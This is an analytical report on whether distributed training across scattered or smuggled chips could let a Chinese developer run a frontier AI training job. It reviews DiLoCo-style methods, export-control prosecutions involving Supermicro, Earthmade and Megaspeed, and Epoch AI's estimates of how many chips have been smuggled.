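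Google has trained models across several data centres for years. Its first Gemini report, quoted in a discussion of *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, describes training Gemini Ultra this way. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reports that by 2024 Google was connecting sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, with another about 50 miles away. Epoch AI reports that Google later split Gemini 2.5's training across nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The analyst Dylan Patel said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

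Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is a recent example. According to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), its several connected buildings hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs that operate as one machine, and the number of GPUs should eventually reach about a million. Meta used the first phase to train its Muse models.

Faults are routine at this size, and a problem in one server can slow or halt the whole job. Lee and colleagues report an average of about 47,000 chip-hours between interruptions, so a job on 100,000 chips would stop roughly every 28 minutes. Even so, Meta's pretraining runs spent more than 85 per cent of their time on useful work.

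Epoch AI designed a hypothetical network of 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre in the eastern United States, drawing 10 gigawatts in total. It calculated that the sites could average the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model in under a quarter of a second and finish a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days. Connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the buildings. Nobody has built anything like it, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites while they can find the power. But the low cost of connecting sites makes it hard to argue that a frontier run must happen in one place.

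Training across several sites requires excellent connections between them. Someone must own or lease the fibre and install switches at both ends, and each site needs thousands of chips to justify the effort. A company renting space from a large data-centre operator could plausibly arrange this, but it would be far harder for the owner of a few dozen servers in an ordinary office building.

### Training with rare synchronisation

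Developers without such fibre can let the sites work separately for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, from a few dozen up to about 500, averaging gradients only among its own chips.
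3. Each site calculates how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these movements and treat the result as a gradient. They apply it to the weights from the start of the round, together with some momentum from earlier rounds, which gives a much better model than simply averaging the weights.
5. All sites take the new weights and begin the next round.

If each round had 500 steps of 20 seconds, the two cities with the 100-gigabit line would exchange data for 160 seconds in every 10,000. The delay would fall from almost 90 per cent of the time to less than 2 per cent.

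But the line still has to carry all 2 terabytes at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. With 24 fragments and one exchange per step, each fragment of a trillion-parameter model is 83 gigabytes and would cross the line in under 7 seconds, well within a 20-second step. Developers can also round the numbers to 4 or 8 bits before sending them, or send only the largest changes.

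In both of these versions, the sites must still wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A site that breaks down can rejoin later. The method also works with different kinds of chip at different sites, which would suit a developer with a mixed collection.

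This approach lowers model quality by an uncertain amount, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI, drawing on earlier experiments with DiLoCo, found that eight sites would need 1.5 times as much compute as one site to train an equally good model. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about six. The table applies this trend to a run that would take 10²⁶ FLOP on a single cluster, again assuming 90 days and 40 per cent utilisation.

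| Number of sites | Compute needed, relative to one site | H100s in total | H100s per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 50,000 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 81,000 | 810 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 200,000 | 20 |

The last two rows are extrapolations far beyond any experiment. The eight-site figure may be too pessimistic, since Douillard and colleagues at Google found almost no loss with eight groups of chips. Their 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. Results were similar for mixture-of-experts models and for models of up to 9 billion parameters. These findings may be consistent with Epoch AI's, because a 1.5-fold difference in compute might well change such averages by only about a point. The Google researchers also report that their method compares better with ordinary training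 as models grow. If that trend continues at the frontier, a developer with a handful of sites would lose little by splitting training among them.

Decoupled DiLoCo, a distributed training method, needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth across eight data centres, compared with 198 for conventional training, according to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide.

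Google's simulations also showed that splitting 1.2 million chips into eight separate groups made training much more reliable. The groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional run that could continue on its surviving chips. But the simulations assumed that each chip would fail about once a year. Meta's figure for Prometheus works out to less than one interruption per chip every five years, so the gain would be much smaller on a cluster that well maintained.

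All of these tests were tiny by frontier standards. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Thousands of scattered servers

Linking a few big sites differs from combining servers scattered across a country. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classifies training runs by how many sites and how many parties are involved. xAI trained Grok 3 at one site, OpenAI directed the training of GPT-4.5 across many sites, and separate contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet. A Chinese company with smuggled servers in a dozen buildings would control the whole run, as OpenAI did, but might have to connect its servers over the internet, as INTELLECT-1's contributors did.

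Training runs over the internet show how much is possible without one connected cluster. Epoch AI calculated that a run like DeepSeek-V3's would take 5,000 years with ordinary data parallelism over 60-megabit home connections. INTELLECT-1, which used at most 112 H100s, relied instead on DiLoCo, a method that synchronises less often. It alternated about 38 minutes of training with more than 8 minutes of synchronising.

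*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) did much better with a far larger model. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200s and an ordinary internet connection. They trained for 20 minutes, then compressed their changes to the model more than 146-fold and exchanged them in about 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing.

Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained conventionally on 2 trillion tokens, scored 65.6 per cent. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 per cent and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and training data have improved since, so the comparison probably favours the newer model. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled,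 but they do show that a competent model of this size can be trained over slow connections.

Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind when it was described in March 2026. By the usual formula, it took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and less than a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. An average of 17 participants contributed in each round, which would amount to about 135 B200s if each participant had eight. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 14,000 B200s for 90 days.

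Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but the volunteer networks that use this method are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A large company or a government doesn't depend on volunteers, so that forecast is weak evidence of what it could do with chips it already controls.

Memory is harder to overcome. In DiLoCo, each site needs a full copy of the model. A server with eight B200s can hold the training state of only about 100 billion parameters, so Covenant-72B came close to the limit for a single server. Eight H100s can hold about 40 billion. For a trillion-parameter model, every site would need around 25 H100 servers on a fast local network, which rules out the 20-chip sites in the table. Developers can instead try to split the model between sites over the internet. Pluralis Research has done this by shrinking the data that passes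 between layers up to 100-fold, but only with models of about 8 billion parameters.

The size of each group of connected chips matters as well as the total number of chips. A developer might make good use of 50,000 chips in ten groups of 5,000, but the same chips in separate eight-chip servers would be nearly useless for pretraining a trillion-parameter model with any method demonstrated so far.

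Europe has the same problem with legally acquired chips. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, divided among clusters that are each too small for frontier work. They find that distributed training could combine these clusters for frontier training but would not ease the overall shortage of chips.

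### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to make many attempts at problems. Servers can generate these attempts independently. Each attempt is only text, and 10,000 tokens take up tens of kilobytes. A central cluster receives the text and a score for each attempt, and only that cluster has to calculate and average gradients.

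Traffic in the other direction is heavier, because the scattered servers need the updated weights. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is a 1-terabyte file, which takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit line. Epoch AI notes that developers often let the servers keep generating with weights two to five steps out of date while the new version arrives. The servers also need much less memory than in pretraining, since they hold only the weights. A 1-terabyte model fits in one server with eight B200s, or in two with eight H100s each.

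The start-up Prime Intellect demonstrated this with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 scattered machines generated attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that did the training. However, the company trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally, so developers who can get a proper cluster may still prefer one to scattered machines.

A developer with one good cluster and many scattered servers could considerably reduce the number of chips it needs in the cluster. Suppose reinforcement learning makes up half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, roughly the share in Grok 4, and that generating attempts takes four fifths of that half, as in INTELLECT-2. The scattered servers could then do 40 per cent of the run. Some of them could even be H20s, whose fast memory suits this work. The central cluster would shrink from 33,000 H100s to about 20,000. Those chips would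 still have to share a fast network or sit in a few large, well-connected sites.

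## How have restricted chips reached China through Southeast Asia?

A cluster of 33,000 H100s, the low estimate for a frontier training run in late 2026, would need more than 4,000 eight-chip servers. Court papers and official statements describe several smuggling channels, one or two of which may have carried servers on that scale. Most of these channels run through Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, and smugglers exploit the many companies that handle a chip between Nvidia and its final user.

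### Who sells to whom

Nvidia seldom deals directly with the company that will run its chips. It mostly supplies server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which build the chips into complete machines. A server maker may supply a data-centre operator directly or go through a distributor and then resellers. Each company knows its own customer but relies on paperwork for information about later buyers. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), an Associated Press report.

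When placing an order, the buyer signs a certificate stating who will use the servers and where, and the server maker's compliance staff look for inconsistencies. On a large order, Nvidia may also try to verify the end user. After delivery, the server maker can audit the customer's premises, and BIS agents can visit the site to see whether the goods are there, which is called an end-use check.

Dishonest buyers can sign certificates too, though, and a site visit shows only what is in the building that day. Nobody tracks the hardware between visits. In recent cases, investigators had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, according to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a chip that could certify its own location.

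American investigators can't expect much help from China either. Importing chips that the United States has banned is not illegal there, as ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China* notes, although Beijing has obstructed imports of the H20 and H200 for its own reasons.

### The usual pattern

The buyer is usually a front company or a small neocloud (a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips) in Southeast Asia. Many companies there have legitimate reasons to buy AI servers, so these orders don't stand out. The United States has generally not required a licence to sell the chips to non-Chinese companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. The buyer declares itself the end user and takes delivery, and the servers are then shipped to Hong Kong or mainland China under false descriptions. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* cites a source who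 says that goods often pass through several jurisdictions and front companies to obscure their origin.

The same article notes that Singapore accounts for nearly 18 per cent of Nvidia's sales but has few end users. That share is poor evidence of smuggling, though people often cite it, because it reflects where customers receive their invoices. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 put actual shipments to Singapore at less than 2 per cent of revenue.

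The first buyer may also be in the United States, where a sale is not an export. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based, Chinese-owned companies had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Such a deal puts one more company between Nvidia and the user, but it isn't proof of smuggling.

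### The main prosecutions

| Case | Hardware and value | Dates | Route | Last reported legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro insiders | Servers worth $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million of them allegedly sent to China in April and May 2025 | 2024–25 | United States, Taiwan, a Southeast Asian company, China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
| Hao Global | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | October 2024 to May 2025 | United States to mainland China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Company and owner pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
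| Singapore server case | Servers worth about $390 million | 2023–24 | Singapore to Malaysia; later destination unproven | Three men charged with fraud |
| Thai order | 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips | October 2023 to early 2024 | China via Thailand, as planned; the sale fell through | Three people charged |
| Earthmade Computer | Servers worth more than $300 million | 2023–24 | Malaysia and Singapore to China | Owner indicted and arrested |

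The Supermicro case is by far the largest. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the server maker and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer". According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang told executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company what to order and worked with them to produce false records showing that company as the end user. Prosecutors say Supermicro delivered the servers through Taiwan, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

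News reports often describe this as a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, but $2.5 billion is what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers. The only amount that the Department of Justice expressly says went to China is the $510 million, which left between late April and mid-May 2025. (The rush may have had a simple cause. A rule due to take effect on 15 May would have required licences for most such sales to Southeast Asia, until officials dropped it that week.)

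The true total is probably higher than $510 million. When Supermicro audited the company's purchases in August 2025, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers because the real ones had already gone to China. At about $280,000 per eight-chip server, the price in the Earthmade case, $510 million would buy only about 1,800 servers.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. According to the indictment, Sun also helped stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025 and lied to the inspecting officer. The plea is strong evidence that servers went to China through this channel, but it doesn't establish every figure in the indictment or prove the case against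 Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Liaw's trial is now set for March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

If the allegations are true, the ordinary checks were unlikely to work, because senior figures at the seller vouched for the buyer, and both the company's auditors and the government's inspector inspected warehouses full of fakes.

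The evidence against Hao Global, a company near Houston, is more complete, because the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, both pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says they received more than $50 million in transfers from China. But the value of the GPUs that reached China may be well below $160 million, because that figure includes attempted exports and the authorities seized more than $50 million of GPUs in the wider operation. The court papers also describe exports from the United States, with no particular role for Southeast Asia, so tighter checks in Singapore or Malaysia wouldn't have stopped them.

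Trump's decision to let some Chinese customers buy Nvidia chips has complicated at least one smuggling prosecution. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that the judge in a Houston case wanted prosecutors to hand over White House communications about the decision. The judge dropped that demand in June 2026 and delayed the trial.

In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines. K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's home affairs minister, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. He said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that investigators did not yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls as its own law, so the charge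 is fraud. A conviction for lying to the suppliers wouldn't necessarily prove that any chips reached China.

Compliance checks stopped the Thai order. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, one of the three defendants ordered the 750 servers in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company, certified that they were not bound for China, and paid over $20 million in advance. During the compliance review, he asked the server maker to add his two partners to the email thread. The server maker noticed that one partner's company was based in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chip designer then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't, and the purchase fell through. An attempt in April 2024 to buy another 500 servers through a second Thai company also failed.

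These are all still allegations, and the defendants seem to have been careless. A more competent front company would have had a plausible website, a real office and no Chinese partner in its correspondence. The case shows that an attentive seller can stop a large order, but not how often that happens.

The newest large case involves Earthmade Computer, a small Californian firm. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) explains that prosecutors allege Earthmade bought servers with false end-user documents and re-exported them through Malaysia and Singapore. Between January and October 2024, the firm received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping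 companies don't normally need hundreds of AI servers, so the payments should have raised questions.

The hardware included both data-centre chips (A100s and H100s) and Nvidia's gaming cards (the RTX 4090 and 5090), according to Rajaraman and colleagues. The gaming cards are fast, but they lack the dedicated links that connect data-centre chips inside a server, which makes them much less useful for training a large model.

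*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a smaller case in Florida, where prosecutors say a fake property company sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In 8-bit speed, those chips are equal to only about 130 H100s. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, of ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s.

### Megaspeed

The largest unresolved case involves Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore. American prosecutors are investigating it but had announced no charges by early December 2026. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg and The New York Times have described the company as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware.

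Those imports reportedly totaled at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia counted about 86,000. The higher figure is consistent with the $4.6 billion total, which works out to about $34,000 per chip, a normal price for a chip and its share of the server. At that price, the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count would be worth about $1.7 billion.

Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could other things. Some chips may have been in boxes, or at sites Nvidia didn't visit. Megaspeed may have passed some to affiliates or customers in countries where they were legal. Import records can also count the same server twice if it crosses two borders. None of these alternatives clearly seems enough to explain 50,000 chips, but nobody has published the evidence needed to tell which explanation is right.

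Separately, C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If its real parent company has its headquarters there, sales to Megaspeed have needed a licence since November 2023, even if every chip stayed in a data centre in Malaysia. Whether the seller knew about the ownership would matter a great deal in any prosecution. If Megaspeed really was Singaporean, renting the chips to Chinese customers would have been broadly lawful. Public discussion of Megaspeed tends to confuse Chinese ownership and rental to Chinese customers with smuggling, but only smuggling involves moving chips to China.

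The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a chronology of the investigations on 17 November. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents inspected the company in person with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

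*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations in server purchases. Alice Huang left Megaspeed that August.

The two American departments said they issued their chronology to correct inaccurate press reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce investigation had stalled after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. The departments' statement gives no date for anything after June 2025, so both accounts could be partly right. Commerce may have made a serious start and then done little until the Department of Justice took over.

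### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Jensen Huang gave evidence twice in the first week of December 2026. On 1 December two House committees interviewed him in private for 11 hours. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he said in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang then agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied.

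Two days later he appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. He again accepted that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had never knowingly diverted anything. He said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done it. This is a weaker defence than the prepared statement of 1 December.

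The lack of proof is also weaker evidence of Megaspeed's innocence than it sounds, because Nvidia did not see everything. Huang said that servers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect them. Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was keeping some of the boxes from its inspectors, he told the committee, and Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list. The incomplete inspections can't establish whether Megaspeed did anything wrong.

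Nvidia argues that it acted before anyone told it to. A spokesperson said Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, the US government's main export blacklist, and that BIS had never sent an "is informed" letter, its formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. This is a reasonable criticism of the government, which had suspected Megaspeed since 2024. But Commerce had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025, so Nvidia knew by June that investigators were interested.

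Nvidia's position is weaker on the period before it stopped selling to Megaspeed. By then, the little-known company had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's hardware. According to the House committee's Republican majority, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done, or why it had stopped. Huang also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board or the government, but denied giving her any sensitive information. No public evidence yet shows that anyone at Nvidia established who owned Megaspeed or who would use the chips, though a chief executive needn't know the details of every customer check, and others at the company may have done the work properly.

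Some senators were as concerned about rental as about smuggling. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complains about chips going to Chinese-owned companies and, in the next sentence, about Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such remote use was mostly legal until the rule of November 2026.

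### How large the channels are

Earthmade allegedly paid about $7.6 million for one order of 27 servers, or about $35,000 a chip if each server held eight. Applying that price to the other channels gives a rough estimate of their size. For Hao Global, which dealt in GPUs rather than whole servers, the table uses an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 a chip.

| Channel | Value or count | Approximate number of Hopper chips |
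|---|---|---|
| 50 diverted shipments traced by C4ADS | $13.4 million | 380 |
| Thai order (not delivered) | 600 servers | 4,800 |
| Hao Global (including attempts) | $160 million | 5,300–6,400 |
| Earthmade | $300 million | 8,500 |
| Singapore case (destination unproven) | $390 million | 11,000 |
| Supermicro, stated to have gone to China | $510 million | 14,500 |
| Megaspeed, chips missing from Nvidia's count | 136,000 less 86,000 | 50,000 |
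| Supermicro, everything the front company bought | $2.5 billion | 71,000 |

Only the last two rows exceed the 33,000 H100s of the low frontier case, and no one has proved that all the chips in either row went to China. The largest quantity that prosecutors expressly say went to China is the $510 million of Supermicro servers, equivalent to fewer than half of those 33,000 H100s. The indictment mentions B200s as well as H100s and H200s. If every server held eight B200s, at perhaps $450,000 per server, the total would be about 9,000 B200s, still short of the 14,000 the low case needs.

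If the full $2.5 billion were spent on B200 servers at that price, it would buy about 44,000 chips, enough for even the high case of a late-2026 run. It is therefore important to know how much of the remaining $2 billion of servers went to China, and Liaw's trial may be the best chance of finding out. The chips would also need to have reached a single developer. The indictment refers to several brokers and to multiple customers and delivery addresses, which suggests that they did not.

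C4ADS used trade records to trace 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments averaged $268,000, about the price of one server. A developer would need thousands of shipments this size to assemble a frontier cluster.

Adding up the cases would not give the total volume of smuggling. The Department of Justice says that the current administration has charged 17 defendants in six investigations, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars, and the Supermicro case must account for most of that value. Smugglers who avoid detection don't appear in these cases. A lawyer told Gerut that most cases take years to build, so they surface late. But allegations can also overstate the total, because some will turn out to be false or exaggerated and two may describe the same servers. Epoch AI has to correct for both undercounting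 and overcounting when it uses a database of allegations to estimate the national total.

The cases contain even less about how the chips were used after they arrived. Prosecutors have to show that the defendants exported controlled goods without a licence, and they can do that without finding the data centre where the goods ended up. In the Earthmade case, an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. In the Supermicro case, the defendants and their brokers allegedly exchanged messages about where in China to send the servers, but the Department of Justice's public account doesn't name the places or the buyers.

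## How many chips have been smuggled?

Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e of computing power into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate. Its 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figures cover only chips that entered the country, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Even if smuggled chips are a small share of Nvidia's sales, a third of China's AI computing power is a lot for the buyers.

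Even the low end of the interval is three times the high-case estimate of 98,000 H100s for a late-2026 frontier run. If the interval is roughly right, smuggling has supplied enough total compute for such a run. But no developer owns the national total, so it matters a good deal whether that total is closer to 200,000 H100e or 2 million.

### From known cases to a national total

Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. The first starts on the export side, with a database of chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025. It excludes attempts known to have failed. Twelve cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed's missing chips for 111,000, which leaves about 30,000 for the other ten cases.

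The Supermicro figure looks too high. Epoch AI assumes that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or about $31,000 a chip. At about $280,000 for an eight-chip Hopper server and $450,000 for an eight-chip B200 server, the same money would buy about 55,000 chips in the same mix, equivalent to about 97,000 H100s.

Epoch AI then allows for chips that never reached China. Prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the Supermicro servers there, but they also say in the indictment that the front company couldn't have stored or used what it was buying, and that most of the servers it ordered for the defendants went on to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

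Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds a physical reason to believe this. The buyer, which press reports identify as a Bangkok firm, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run its servers, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Epoch AI counts between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips as smuggled. It also reduces the whole count by about 20 per cent to allow for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides the result by the share of smuggling that has been discovered. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of the smuggled chips, the true total is four times what they have found.

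Since every one of these numbers is uncertain, Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain number from a plausible range, does the arithmetic, and repeats the process many times. In a simplified version, one draw might go like this:

1. The computer picks 70 per cent as the share of Supermicro chips that reached China, which gives 99,000 H100e.
2. It picks 30 per cent for Megaspeed's missing chips, which adds 33,000.
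3. The smaller cases add 30,000, for a total of 162,000.
4. It picks 85 per cent for the accuracy of the reporting, which reduces the total to 138,000.
5. It picks a detection rate of 40 per cent. Dividing by 0.4 gives 344,000 H100e.

If the next draw changed only the detection rate, to 15 per cent, it would give 918,000. After thousands of draws, the median is the middle result, and the 90 per cent interval is the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 5 per cent. The simulation calculates how much uncertainty the combined assumptions imply, but it adds no new evidence.

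Epoch AI's export-side simulation has a median of about 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The table varies the detection rate and the share of Megaspeed's missing chips that went to China, and holds the other assumptions at middle values (three quarters of the Supermicro chips arrived, and the reporting is 80 per cent accurate).

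| Detection rate | No Megaspeed chips | Half of them | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090,000 | 1,530,000 | 1,970,000 |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 60% | 180,000 | 255,000 | 330,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

Raising the assumed detection rate from 10 to 80 per cent cuts the total by a factor of eight, while switching between the best and worst assumptions about Megaspeed changes it by less than a factor of two. In the middle column, the totals at 10 and 80 per cent are close to the two ends of Epoch AI's export-side interval.

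There is little direct evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch AI's median estimate of about 25 per cent draws on research into other offences, which puts detection at 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. Epoch AI argues that detection should be more common than in some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

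That seems right, but the rate has to apply to the volume of chips, and two cases account for nearly all the known volume. A rate of 25 per cent therefore implies undiscovered smuggling equal to about three more cases the size of Supermicro and three more the size of Megaspeed. Operations worth billions of dollars ought to be harder to hide than small consignments, although the Supermicro scheme allegedly ran through 2024 and 2025 before anyone was charged. A rate of 40 per cent would be about as defensible and would lower the middle figure in the table from 610,000 to about 380,000.

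### Counting the sellers

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers of smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took this method, and many of the numbers, from Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors, 25 of whom its reporters contacted directly, were advertising banned chips online. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number of distributors in their own searches. They allowed for the true number being half or double that, and assumed that the average seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

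The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller per year. Multiplying them gives 118,000 chips for 2024.

The volume per seller is the weak point of the estimate. The press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of only about 200 chips a year per seller, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would have moved 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist went higher because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few sellers of that size could easily account for most of the trade. This is plausible, but it means most of the estimated volume comes from large sellers about whom very little is known.

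Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for card listings. If those averages held for all the listings, the total stock in December 2024 was around 100,000 GPUs. Some of the listings were probably fake, and the largest deals may never have appeared online. Grunewald and Fist treat the search mainly as evidence that a market exists.

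Epoch AI kept the CNAS ranges for 2024 but changed them for 2025. It widened the range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200 because there was less reporting. It also raised the ceiling on sales per seller to 40,000 chips a year for April to July, when the United States had stopped H20 sales and the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips. It then assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, and scaled up the total to include the rest. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

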